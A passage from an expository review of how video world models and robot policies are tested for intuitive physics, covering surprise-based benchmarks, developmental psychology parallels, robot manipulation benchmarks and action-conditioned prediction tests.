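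The GRASP result has some support from other work. *Temporal Reversal Asymmetry* compares prediction errors for forward and reversed versions of 380 physics simulations. For V-JEPA 2, the gap between the two errors depended on how much energy the objects lost. The gap was near zero when the motion was reversible and when objects stopped almost at once. It was largest at intermediate levels, for example when an object kept half its speed at each bounce, so that the loss stayed visible throughout. V-JEPA 2's error therefore responds to at least one physical property in some scenes, even though the model did not account for the platform in others.

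### Physical information without reliable surprise

A model with a poor surprise score can still encode some information about physics. Joseph and colleagues, whose classifiers could separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos, found evidence of this when they suppressed parts of V-JEPA 2 that process local changes over time. Performance on physics and time-related tasks fell substantially, while recognition of still images hardly changed. The classifiers were therefore using information about how events unfold as well as how the scenes look.

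More powerful classifiers also find information in IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* uses a strict four-video rule under which guessing succeeds one time in six. Classifiers that could combine information across time got 66.0% of scenes right with V-JEPA 2 and 73.9% with VideoMAE, which learned by filling in missing pixels. VideoMAEv2 reached 58.8% under the same rule, although its prediction error had picked out the impossible video in only 53.8% of pairs.

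There are at least three reasons why a model might contain this information and still not produce a higher error:

- **The information may be in the wrong layer.** It is strongest in the middle of V-JEPA 2's encoder and weaker towards the output, where the tester calculates the error.
- **A violation may move the representation very little.** In Hristov and colleagues' measurements, it shifted V-JEPA 2's final layer by about 2% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, against 8% for a change of hue. A classifier can learn to give a small difference a large weight, while the error adds up all the differences equally.
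- **The predictor may not use it.** The encoder can represent both the sphere and the platform while the predictor still fails to work out that one will stop the other.

Work on damaged video confirms that the distance between two representations is a poor guide to how much information has been lost. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) tested whether a classifier could still name the action in videos of people handling objects after large parts of each video were removed. With the heaviest damage, the VideoPrism encoder's representation was still more than 98% similar to that of the original video, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 2.7%. With V-JEPA 2.1, accuracy was 46.1%. When the videos were played backwards, classifiers using V-JEPA models were also the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. The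 V-JEPA encoders clearly represent the direction of events, even if their prediction errors don't reflect it.

The difference between containing information about violations and being surprised by them matters if a robot plans with the predictor, because information that never reaches the predictions cannot stop the robot's arm from hitting the box. A developer could instead train a classifier on the middle layers and use it as an alarm, but the classifier would need examples of violations to learn from, and it would have to recognise kinds missing from those examples. We can learn little from the IntPhys 2 results about whether it could, because so many of the scenes share a set-up that a classifier tested on a new scene has probably been trained on the same set-up.

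### Why V-JEPA can still score 98% on IntPhys

None of this shows that V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys was wrong. A model that merely reacted to certain frames would have done poorly on the matched sets of four. Abrupt motion could explain success on visible violations, but it cannot easily explain a smaller V-JEPA model's near-perfect score on object-permanence pairs where the violation was hidden. In those scenes, the model's prediction error depended on what had gone behind the screen.

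Comparing paired videos also cancels out most of the influences that the controls exposed. Both videos in a pair have the same colours, the same orientation and nearly the same movements, so a model's surprise score can depend on all of these and still be slightly higher for the impossible video. Hu and colleagues' finding about mirrored videos is therefore compatible with high pairwise accuracy. A robot has no matching video to compare against, so these influences remain in its surprise score.

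Pairing does not explain the failure on the platform, because those clips also shared their opening frames. The likelier explanation is that the falling sphere tests support and solidity, which IntPhys does not cover. On GRASP, V-JEPA did well on support, but training brought no significant gain on solidity. If a model's surprise is higher when an object stops than when it falls, the model would do better on tests where objects hang in the air and worse on tests where they pass through a surface. That fits both results, but Hristov and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, not the original V-JEPA, so the connection is a guess.

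The models and settings also differed. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that worked best for each principle, while Hristov and colleagues kept one fixed split in the sphere experiment. Xu and Cai's table describes a small model early in its training. Neither team tested V-JEPA 2.1, a later release, which might do better. A tester could find out by running the sphere experiment on it with the same clips and threshold procedure, then repeating it with a cup set down on a counter and a cup let go just beyond the edge.

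## Testing physical understanding through what a robot does

A robot might have a high surprise score when a cup vanishes and still reach for the wrong place when asked to fetch one. Children show a similar gap. In looking-time experiments, infants of a few months react when one solid object seems to pass through another, yet two-year-olds often search in the wrong place when they need the same principle to find a toy. Testers need to understand this gap before they draw strong conclusions from a surprise score or from a robot's failure to find something.

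### Why two-year-olds look in the wrong place

Piaget described an early example, which psychologists call the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy under box A several times, and the infant finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it under box B, in full view and just as easy to reach. Infants of ten months or younger typically still search under box A, an error they usually stop making by twelve months. Forgetting, habit and immature planning are all possible causes. Researchers have got ten-month-olds to search correctly by standing them up when the toy is hidden under B, which gives them no new information about the toy.

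The failures at age two are more surprising. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, started from an experiment in which four-month-olds repeatedly saw an object fall to the floor of a small stage. The experimenter added a shelf above the floor, put up a screen and dropped the object again. The infants looked longer if it turned up on the floor than if it turned up on the shelf. Hood and colleagues showed two-year-olds a similar sequence with a ball, put one cup on the shelf and another below it, and asked the children to find the ball. The ball was always in the upper cup, except in a baseline group that saw nothing fall and had to guess. Each group had 30 children:

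| What the children saw beforehand | Chose the upper cup |
|---|---|
| The ball landing on the floor three times, before the shelf went in | 40% |
| The ball landing on the shelf three times | 80% |
| No falling ball | 83% |

The baseline group preferred the upper cup, probably because it was easier to reach. Most children who had seen the ball land on the floor instead chose a cup the ball could not have reached. Of 15 children aged about two and a half, however, 14 chose correctly.

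The two-year-olds may have gone back to where they had last seen the ball. Hood and colleagues therefore ran a version with no earlier landings, in which the shelf was only sometimes present. Twenty two-year-olds were right on 45% of trials, no better than guessing, so habit is not the whole explanation. But this version began with a guessing game, which may have encouraged the children to keep guessing.

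In *Where's the ball?* (2000), Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball down a ramp behind a screen with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall showed above the screen, so the child only had to open the door beside the wall. Only the three-year-olds did this reliably. In *Representation of Objects and Events* (2003), Keen suggested that the infant and toddler results may conflict because the tasks make different demands.

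Keen and Shutts (2007), in *Object and event representation in toddlers*, review experiments that removed or changed those demands:

- **Reasoning about the wall.** The children watched the ball roll and stop before the screen came down, so they no longer had to work out where it would stop. Only two of 18 two-year-olds scored above chance.
- **Noticing the wall.** Wrapping the wall in flashing red lights, or making the ball hit it with a loud clunk, raised scores by a few percentage points at most. In an eye-tracking study, children looked at the wall on 20% of trials, and they chose the right door on only 25% of those, which is what guessing would give.
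- **Keeping track of the ball.** With a transparent screen, the children could see the ball pass between the doors. Two-year-olds were right on 39% of trials, and they usually lost the ball if they looked away before opening a door.
- **Seeing part of the object.** The experimenters replaced the ball with a toy car that had a pompom on a short antenna. When the pompom showed through a window in the door, the children were nearly always right. When the wall showed through the window instead, they were at chance.

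These results make it unlikely that the failures on the ramp came from not knowing that one solid object can't pass through another. Looking times also support this conclusion. In one study, children aged two and a half and three looked longer when the ball appeared on the wrong side of the wall, but the younger group still failed when they had to search for the ball.

Hood and colleagues proposed that judging an outcome is easier than predicting it. A child who sees the ball below the shelf has all the information needed to notice the conflict, while a child who has to search must work out the ball's location in advance. A later experiment tested this with a puppet that opened doors for two-year-olds. The children looked longer when there was no ball behind the correct door than when there was none behind a wrong door. Keen and Shutts take this as evidence that the children had predicted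 the exact spot. But the open door also showed them the empty ramp beside the wall, so they may have worked out only then that the ball should have been there.

Keen and Shutts argue that two-year-olds can reason about the wall when they can see the whole layout, but struggle when they have to imagine part of it. When children placed a doll on an open ramp to "catch" the ball, they were right 49% of the time after the ramp's direction changed. With a screen in the way, they were right 32% of the time, while guessing among the four doors would give 25%.

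Detecting a violation therefore does not show that an agent can use the knowledge behind it to guide an action. A robot's good surprise score for the vanishing cup is not evidence that its arm will avoid the place where the cup is hidden. A failed action also does not show that the knowledge is missing, since the toddlers failed at a search that depended on solidity even though other evidence suggested that they knew about it.

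### Animal-AI and its hidden food

The highest level of Gunning's exam for DARPA would have required models to solve problems as well as watch events. An early set of tests that required machines to act came from research on animals. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a simulated arena where an agent looks for green and yellow balls that stand in for food. They released it with a competition, which drew more than 60 entrants, and kept the test tasks secret so that entrants could not train on them.

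The organisers later published all 900 tasks, which are divided into ten levels. Level 1 tests whether the agent can reach food, and level 8 tests object permanence and working memory by hiding the food behind other objects. A tester cannot simply calculate how often an agent would succeed by luck in an arena with ramps and walls. In a later paper with the same main title, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) supply agents that move at random, so that their scores can serve as the chance level.

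In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had the multimodal language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the agent. Each model attempted 40 of the tasks three times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 59 children aged six to ten who had done the same tasks. The models passed some tasks at the two easiest levels and very few of the harder ones, which included tasks with hidden food. The children did better at every level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no consistent difference on the three easiest levels.

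The models are now more than two years old, and their scores were hard to interpret even at the time. The children could adjust their movement at every moment, whereas the language models wrote short scripts, such as "turn 180 degrees", and received a new picture only after each script finished. A model could therefore turn straight past the food without seeing it. Models often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed the ball and had to come back. They were also limited to 30 scripts per task, which Mecattaf and colleagues say particularly handicapped them on tasks that needed many fine adjustments. A model that failed at level 8 may not have expected hidden food to persist, or it may just have steered badly.

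### Robot arms in cluttered rooms

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent test of this kind, uses a simulated robot arm in household scenes. Its task categories are based on the work of three psychologists. Baillargeon's work on infants inspired tasks in which clutter surrounds, covers or encloses an object. James Gibson's idea of affordances, the actions an object or surface permits, inspired tasks that involve grasping things by the appropriate part and stacking blocks in order of size. Piaget's stages of cognitive development inspired a task in which the robot sees an object disappear under one of two mugs.

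The researchers tested five policies without training them on the tasks. Four are vision-language-action models: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The fifth, DreamZero, is a world action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements. Each task had 500 or 1,000 scenes.

| Task | What the arm has to do | Success, worst to best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick with occlusion | Lift an object surrounded by clutter | 2.8% to 18.0% |
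| Pick with covering | Lift an object that has others on top of it | 2.8% to 14.0% |
| Pick with containment | Open a drawer and lift out an object | 0% for all five |
| Pack with occlusion | Put an object and the clutter around it in a box | 2.2% to 12.1% |
| Pack with covering | Put an object and the pile on top of it in a box | 4.3% to 14.2% |
| Pick with affordance | Lift an object by the right part, such as a hot pan by its handle | 9.4% to 26.6% |
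| Stack with affordance | Stack two to four blocks, largest at the bottom | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Pick with object permanence | Lift the mug that covers a ball | 0% to 0.3% |

No policy reached 30% on any task. A planner scored 100% on all of them, but only because Guru and colleagues kept just the scenes in which it had succeeded. The planner also had information that the policies lacked, including a list of workable grasps for each object. Its score confirms only that the arm can physically do each task, not that it can do so safely, because the planner made no attempt to avoid collisions and could knock things over on the way. In the picking tasks, a lift counts as a success even if the arm has hit other things.

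The 0% score on the drawer task is weak evidence about whether the policies understand containers. The object starts inside the closed drawer, so the robot never sees it go in. The robot also has to find the handle, pull the drawer open and grasp the object within about 33 seconds. Guru and colleagues left this task out of their detailed analysis because it was probably too different from anything in the policies' training.

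#### The effect of clutter

On the task with surrounding clutter, success fell by more than half when there were five or more other objects close to the target, compared with none. To find out why, the researchers watched 611 attempts by π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2 and sorted them by outcome:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Touched no object that it could have grasped | 29% |
| Went for the wrong object | 26% |
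| Touched the right object but failed to grasp it | 26% |
| Succeeded | 15% |
| Hit clutter on the way to the right object | 4% |

Choosing the wrong object explained almost all of the drop in success between sparse and cluttered scenes. In a kitchen, a robot might pick up a glass instead of the cup next to it. These errors were failures to recognise the target, which a test of physical expectations would not have revealed.

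The policies tended to succeed in the same scenes. All three succeeded together in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their successes had been independent. Guru and colleagues suspect that the cause is shared training data. All five policies had trained on DROID, a collection of robot recordings. In a sample of 396 DROID episodes, only about 17% had four or more objects near the target. This explanation is plausible, but the overlap alone does not establish it, because scenes with little clutter and an easily grasped target would be easier for any policy, whatever it had trained on.

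Simulation could also have exaggerated the failures. The researchers compared the simulated results with 295 attempts by real robots in cluttered scenes. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.79. With only five policies, this is better evidence for using the benchmark to rank them than for any particular percentage.

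### What a score near zero means

The mug task appears to test object permanence directly. Two upside-down mugs hang in the air above a surface, with a ball under one of them. The robot briefly sees the ball before the mugs drop and cover it. The arm must stay still for the first five seconds and then lift the mug covering the ball. The policies scored 0% to 0.3%, which might suggest that they do not expect a hidden ball to continue existing.

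They can't show this, because a robot with no idea where the ball is should still be right half the time. Its success rate is the product of two probabilities:

success = chance of choosing the right mug × chance of lifting the mug it chooses

If the arm guesses which mug to lift, the first factor is 0.5, so an arm that always lifted the mug it chose would score 50%. Such an arm could score close to zero only by choosing the wrong mug nearly every time, which would require information about where the ball was. The second factor must therefore be tiny. If π0.5 was guessing, its score of 0.3% means that it lifted the mug it chose about six times in 1,000.

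None of the five policies keeps a memory of earlier camera images, so once the mugs have dropped, they have no record of the ball and can do no better than guess. The fall from 50% to almost nothing needs another explanation, such as a failure to grasp the mugs or to understand the instruction. A policy could get this score even if it expected hidden objects to persist in every other situation.

Guru and colleagues ran two further systems that make the calculation possible. A separate grasping policy that picked a mug at random succeeded 17.3% of the time. Since half of its choices were right, it must have lifted the mug it chose about 34.6% of the time, so these mugs are hard to lift. The researchers then had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model for reasoning about robot scenes, remember the ball and point to the mug for the same grasping policy. Success rose to 28.2%. Dividing by 34.6% gives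 an estimate of how often the model chose the right mug:

28.2 / 34.6 ≈ 82%

This estimate assumes that both mugs are equally easy to lift, and the margins of error on the two scores are consistent with anything from roughly 70% to more than 90%. Even so, a system that succeeded less than a third of the time seems to have identified the ball's location correctly in most of the scenes.

### Control tasks for a robot that fails

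Separating these causes requires control tasks that keep everything else about the test the same. The hot-pan task includes such a control. Success rates roughly doubled when Guru and colleagues counted any successful lift, regardless of which part of the object the arm held. So the policies could often pick the object up, but they held it by the wrong part. More specific instructions, such as to pick up the pan by the handle, made little difference.

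For a robot that fails to fetch a cup from behind a box, a tester could use these controls:

| Possible reason for the failure | Control task |
|---|---|
| The arm cannot grasp the cup | Put the cup in the same place without the box |
| The arm cannot get past the box | Use a transparent box |
| The robot cannot pick out the cup | Put the cup in view among other objects, and record which one the arm goes for |
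| The robot does not understand the instruction | Ask it to touch the left or right box, with nothing hidden |
| The robot cannot remember a location | Flash a light above one of two boxes, wait, then ask it to touch that box |
| The robot does not expect the cup to persist | Hide the cup, with the same positions and delays as in the controls |

If a robot passes every control and fails only when the cup is hidden, that is evidence of a problem with object permanence. If it also fails to remember the light, its failure with the hidden cup adds little evidence. A useful intermediate test between the transparent box and full hiding would be to leave part of the cup visible, like the pompom on the toy car.

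The tester should identify the kind of failure from the simulator's own records or by watching the attempt, because automatic judges are still unreliable. Guru and colleagues gave several vision-language models frames from the 611 attempts and asked them to choose among the five outcomes. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, averaged about 52% and labelled 62 of the 92 successful lifts as failed grasps.

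### Inferring abilities from patterns of success

Comparing scores by eye is hard with seven or eight abilities and thousands of tasks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) automated the comparison in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, using O-PIAAGETS, a set of object-permanence tests built in Animal-AI. In some tests, food drops out of sight behind one of three barriers, and in others it drops into one of up to twelve holes. The controls use transparent barriers or holes too shallow to hide the food, and simpler tasks test whether the agent can climb ramps and avoid lava.

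The method has four steps:

1. Describe each task by its demands, such as the distance to the food, the time it is out of sight, the number of hiding places and whether there is lava.
2. Give the agent an unknown level of each ability, in the same units as the demand where possible. Memory, for example, is in seconds.
3. Write down how the abilities and demands together determine the chance of success.
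4. Use Bayes' rule to find the ability levels that best explain the agent's pattern of successes and failures.

For many of the abilities, the third step uses the logistic function:

chance of meeting the demand = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

If an agent's memory ability is two seconds, it has an 88% chance of coping when the food is visible throughout, 50% when the food is hidden for two seconds and 12% when it is hidden for four. The method then multiplies the chances for each ability, because good eyesight cannot make up for an inability to move. It also allows for random noise.

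Suppose the kitchen robot lifts a visible cup 90% of the time and remembers the light 90% of the time. If fetching a hidden cup required only those two abilities, the robot should succeed about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, that is about 0.12 times the predicted rate, and the controls have ruled out grasping and memory as the main cause of the shortfall.

#### Achilles heels and fraudsters

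To check the method, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One invented 30 artificial agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks. The other received only the results and had to work out what each agent could do. It described about three-quarters of the agents correctly. Four of them show where the method works and where it fails:

| How the agent behaved | Overall success | What the second team concluded |
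|---|---|---|
| Passed any task with a probability of 50% | 50% | It succeeds at random |
| Passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with lava | 53% | It has object permanence but cannot cope with lava |
| Passed 95% of tasks, but only 10% if a bright green barrier hid the food | 88% | It has object permanence and a slight problem with lava |
| Went to where it had last seen the food | 99% | It has object permanence and no particular weakness |

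The random agent and the agent that failed at lava have almost the same overall score, but the second is far more predictable. Burden and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On tasks held back from the analysis, predictions for the lava agent scored 0.067 when based on its inferred abilities and 0.250 when based on its overall success rate. They call agents like this one "Achilles heel" agents because they have object permanence and one specific weakness, which the method usually found.

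It could only find weaknesses that someone had included in the list of demands. The second team had left out the colour of the barriers, so it blamed lava for failures that green barriers had caused. Someone testing a real robot could make the same mistake by leaving out reflective surfaces or an unusual camera angle, and would have no first team to reveal the right answer.

The last agent in the table is one of two "fraudsters", which had no object permanence but succeeded by heading for where they last saw the food. This rule fails only in some tasks based on an experiment with day-old chicks. In these tasks, the food rolls away, the lights go out, and the food changes direction in the dark and ends up behind a barrier. When the lights come back on, the food could be in only one place, and an agent that follows the rule runs into lava. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were of this kind, so the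 failures barely affected the inferred abilities. Burden and colleagues conclude that the analysis should have given these tasks more weight.

A robot could pass the cup-and-box test with the same rule. The mug task has this weakness too, because the ball never moves after the mug covers it. To catch such a robot, a tester could cover a cup with one of two identical bowls, then slide the bowls past each other so that they swap places with the cup still hidden. A robot that goes to the last place it saw the cup would lift the wrong bowl every time. If it had already shown in a control task that it could lift either bowl, a score of zero would be evidence that it was following this rule, because a robot that was guessing would be right half the time.

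## Testing whether a model predicts the results of a robot's actions

Planning requires a model whose predictions change with the robot's actions. Even a perfect score on matched pairs of videos does not show that a model meets this requirement. If a model predicts the same future whether the gripper closes around the cup or a centimetre short of it, a planner cannot use those predictions to choose between the two movements.

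Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, do not count a video generator as a world model just because it produces plausible videos. The predictions must also cover actions that go wrong, since a planner can reject a bad movement only if the model predicts the bad result.

### Swapping in the wrong action

A tester can use recordings of a robot at work to check whether a model takes the action into account at all:

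1. Give the model the earlier frames and the action the robot took, and measure the error in its prediction of the next frame.
2. Keep all the frames the same, but replace the action with one from another clip, and measure the error again.
3. Divide the second error by the first.

A ratio of 1 means the wrong action made no difference. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) ran this test in two simulated tasks. In PushT, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They also ran a version that kept the right action but replaced the outcome with one from another clip, as if the scene had jumped to a different state.

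Boylan and Hokamp compared two ways of training the same network. Both have to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same code and prediction becomes trivial. The method from *LeWorldModel* forces the codes to spread out in a bell-curve distribution. Their own method makes the network identify which action led from one image to the next.

| Task | Training method | Error ratio, wrong action | Error ratio, wrong outcome | Planning success |
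|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 152 | 1,246 | 93.2% |
| PushT | Boylan and Hokamp | 9.6 | 40 | 86.7% |
| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel | 274 | 835 | 66.2% |
| OGBench-Cube | Boylan and Hokamp | 82 | 434 | 78.8% |

Both kinds of swap raised the error in at least 99.95% of clips, so the predictions depend on the action. Boylan and Hokamp warn against using the ratios to compare models, because each model's ratio is relative to its own normal error. A model whose error rises from 0.001 to 0.1 has a ratio of 100, while one whose error rises from 0.01 to 0.5 has a ratio of only 50, even though its error increased by about five times as much.

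This test is also easy, because an action from another clip will often send the arm somewhere quite different, whereas a planner has to choose between similar movements, such as two grasps a centimetre apart. Nor does a high ratio show that the predictions are right. Suppose a model always predicts that the arm will go where the action sends it and that the cup will rise when the gripper closes. The model would pass, because the wrong action would put the arm in the wrong place and raise the error, but it could never predict a missed grasp. A tester should therefore score the cup separately from the arm.

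#### Jumps and colour changes

The surprise test in *LeWorldModel* changed the scene but not the action. In PushT, OGBench-Cube and a navigation task called TwoRoom, either an object abruptly changed colour or one or more objects jumped to a random place. The jumps raised the surprise score significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01), while the colour changes raised it less, and not significantly.

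A model that tracks positions should behave this way. But a non-significant increase is not evidence that the error stayed the same, and Hristov and colleagues' recolouring experiment showed that colour does affect this model's error. The jumps are also weak evidence about whether the model uses the action, because if no action could have moved the object that far, even a model that ignored actions would have a large error. Boylan and Hokamp's test with the wrong outcome has the same limitation.

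### Comparing predictions with a real robot

To check a predicted result, a tester needs to know what the action really did. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave each model the first camera image and the full sequence of recorded movements, then compared the video it generated with the real one. The test recordings made under human control last about two minutes and each contain several attempts, about 40% of which failed.

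In one recording, the gripper closed but missed the fruit, while the video a model predicted showed the gripper lifting it. A robot planning with that model would get no indication that it needed to adjust its grasp.

Duan and colleagues tested seven models, all of which predicted the position of the arm or hand better than that of the object it handled. For the first 30 seconds of recordings from the AgiBot G2 robot, the small version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The score combines the distance between matching points in the predicted and recorded videos with the confidence of each match, so it is not a percentage of correct predictions.

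The gap between the arm and object scores is understandable, since the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on contact, grip and weight. It is easy to miss in the overall results because Cosmos 3's combined position score, 67.4, is the average of the two.

#### The decline over long recordings

Five of the seven models took part in the tests on the AgiBot G2. The table gives their scores for physical outcomes, such as whether the gripper is holding the fruit, and for position:

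| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full recording | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

Every score fell over the longer period, as expected when a model builds each prediction on its earlier ones. Cosmos 3 had the second-best overall score for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. A 30-second test would have ranked them in the wrong order for a two-minute task.

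GE-Sim 2.0 did best, but it had already been trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot that resembles this one. On a different robot, YAM, its outcome score for full recordings was 49, while Cosmos 3's was 63. A model's score on one robot may therefore not hold for another.

Since about 40% of the attempts failed, a model that predicted success for every attempt and got everything else right would score roughly 60 for outcomes. On full recordings from the AgiBot G2, only GE-Sim 2.0 reached that level. The other models must have got many successful attempts wrong too, so a bias towards success cannot explain all their errors.

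The true outcome scores may be even lower, because the vision-language model that judged the outcomes seems to accept some wrong ones. Duan and colleagues checked it on 40 events by showing it an earlier frame, from before the described change. A perfect judge would have given these frames a score of zero, but the score fell by only 68% on average. In a separate study, people comparing two generated videos agreed with the benchmark's measures about 90% of the time.

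The main results combine failed and successful attempts, so they don't show how often a model shows a successful grasp when the real robot missed. A tester should report both the share of real failures that the model shows as failures and the share of real successes that it shows as successes.

### How training could turn failures into successes

People usually record robot demonstrations to show a task done properly. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 recorded attempts to grasp a piece of fruit, of which 980 succeed. If the images are too blurred to show whether the fingers are around the fruit, the model can still be right 98% of the time by always predicting a lift. Even with sharp images, so few failures give the model little evidence about how close the fingers need to be.

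Adding failed attempts to the training data helps only if the model can tell them from successes. Duan and colleagues deliberately made about 20% of the attempts in their AgiBot training data failed or poor ones, so that models could learn what happens when an action goes wrong. But when a grasp is ambiguous, a lift is still the most likely outcome in such data. The seven models also differ in design and earlier training, so we can't tell from comparing them whether demonstrations caused the bias.

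*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes the more general explanation that generated videos depart from reality mostly where the training data contain few examples of a given action in a given situation. A collection of successful demonstrations contains few examples of missed grasps.

#### Successful demonstrations compared with noisy ones

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, varied the training data directly. They took an existing world model and retrained only the part that predicts what happens next. They did this three times, each with 100,000 interactions but a different kind of data:

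- a uniform sweep of the robot's workspace
- successful demonstrations only
- demonstrations with random noise added to the actions

They then tested each version in two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a target and inserting a peg into the side of a box. From the same starting state, they ran the original action and a slightly altered one in both the simulator and the model, and compared the difference that the alteration made:

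error = ‖predicted difference − true difference‖ / ‖true difference‖

If the altered push moves the cube two centimetres further in the simulator but only half a centimetre further in the model, the error is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that predicts no difference scores 1. Always placing the cube three centimetres too far to the left doesn't add to a model's error, because the offset is the same for both pushes and cancels when their predicted positions are subtracted.

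The version trained on successful demonstrations and the version trained on noisy ones predicted the state of the scene about equally well. But the noisy version was about 16% more accurate at predicting the effect of an altered push, and about 48% more accurate with the peg. Measuring only ordinary prediction error would have missed this difference. The version trained on the uniform sweep was worst on both measures, so varied training data was not enough on its own.

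These results suggest that training only on successful attempts makes a model less reliable when an action changes, but they cover only two tasks. The noisy training data also resembled the test, which may explain some of its advantage. The test requires returning the scene to exactly the same state, so for now it works only in simulation. In the kitchen, a tester could approximate it by marking the cup's position on the counter and repeating the same grasp from slightly different distances, including some where the robot misses the cup.

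### Scenes that change while the camera looks away

Turning the camera is an action too. If the robot turns away from a filling sink to fetch a cup, its model should predict more water in the sink when the robot turns back. This requires more than object permanence, because a model that only remembered the old scene would predict the old water level.

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten video generators against 360 real and simulated videos. In each video, an object moves or changes, goes out of view as the camera turns away, and later reappears. The models had to generate the whole sequence from the first frame and a text description, and some also received the camera's path. Software then searched for the object in the frames after its return. The score is the share of those frames in which the software found the object, multiplied by its average confidence.

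The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58, and none of the others reached 0.4. Finding the object in 65% of the frames with 90% confidence would also give a score of about 0.58. Even a perfect video may not score 1, so a tester should also calculate the score for the real videos.

This score measures only whether the object returns, not whether it has changed correctly, so a candle that reappears at its original height would still count. To check the changes, Chen and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about the videos. HunyuanWorldPlay passed 56% of the questions about memory. LTX-Video passed 57%, but it barely moved the camera, so the object often never left the picture.

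Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, avoided this problem by first checking that the process had started and that the object was really hidden. Their 225 tasks include burning matches, pouring water and falling dominoes. Every model succeeded in fewer than 10% of them. In videos generated by Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process continued 85% of the time when it stayed in full view, but only 17% of the time when something interrupted the view. In one video, an air mattress stopped deflating when the lights went out. The visible version is a control, like the transparent box in a search test, and shows that the models could usually generate the process.

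Both benchmarks rely partly on a language model's judgement. *World Observer* (2026) criticises this approach because an object's reappearance can look natural even if the object is in the wrong place. In a simulator, a tester can compare the predicted position with the true one. These tests also provide only indirect evidence about robots, because the models followed text or camera instructions rather than commands to a robot arm. *LiveWorld* (2026) describes a model that may keep better track of hidden objects, because it stores moving objects separately from the background and keeps updating them while they are out of view.

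### Whether better predictions go with better behaviour

Few benchmarks can show whether a model's predictions help a robot act. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. None of the 34 in their category for world-model evaluation, which includes IntPhys and IntPhys 2, runs a closed-loop test. This is partly because they put four benchmarks that turn predictions into executed actions in a separate category. If those are included, four of 38 run closed-loop tests. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare a policy that uses a world model with one that goes directly from images to actions.

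Boylan and Hokamp's results allow a small comparison between surprise ratios and planning performance. In PushT, the training method with the higher ratios also led to better planning. Boylan and Hokamp consider this consistent with other evidence that their own method captures the block's position and angle less well. In OGBench-Cube, the method with the lower ratios led to better planning, by 78.8% to 66.2%. Neither result is strong evidence, because the ratios are a poor way to compare models.

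Results on a harder task offer some support for a link between accurate prediction and success. A robot arm had to manipulate a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube. Boylan and Hokamp's method succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 58% for LeWorldModel's. They suggest that more accurate short-range predictions may be part of the reason. Random actions succeeded in 52% of trials, so LeWorldModel's planning helped little, if at all.

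The clearest evidence against relying on prediction error comes from models that collapse, giving every image the same code. When Boylan and Hokamp trained a model in TwoRoom without a safeguard against collapse, its prediction error in training fell almost to zero, but it succeeded in only 28% of trials. With either of two safeguards, it succeeded in at least 85%. A tester who compared raw prediction errors would have chosen the worst model. The action-swap test should expose a collapsed model, because substituting the wrong action can hardly raise the error when every image has the same code.

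A model can also contain more accurate information than another and still plan less well. In the paper *LeWorldModel*, a linear readout recovered the angle of the PushT block more accurately from a rival model, DINO-WM, than from LeWorldModel (correlations of 0.98 and 0.90), but LeWorldModel planned better in that task.

The realism of a generated video is a poor guide to how useful its predictions are. *RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts generated videos into robot movements and runs them in a simulator. According to its project page, in one set of tests a Cosmos model succeeded 40% of the time at pushing a button, 23% at picking up an object and 0% at pouring water. Some of these failures may come from the conversion, because software can misread the movements in a correct video. Jena and colleagues report that visual quality also did not guarantee success in World-in-World,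 another of the four benchmarks that execute predictions.

A model's prediction accuracy may well be linked to the robot's behaviour, but this depends on which prediction errors the tester measures. When a robot reaches for a cup in a kitchen, a small error in the cup's predicted position can make it miss, while errors in the background matter little.

### Using a world model to test a policy

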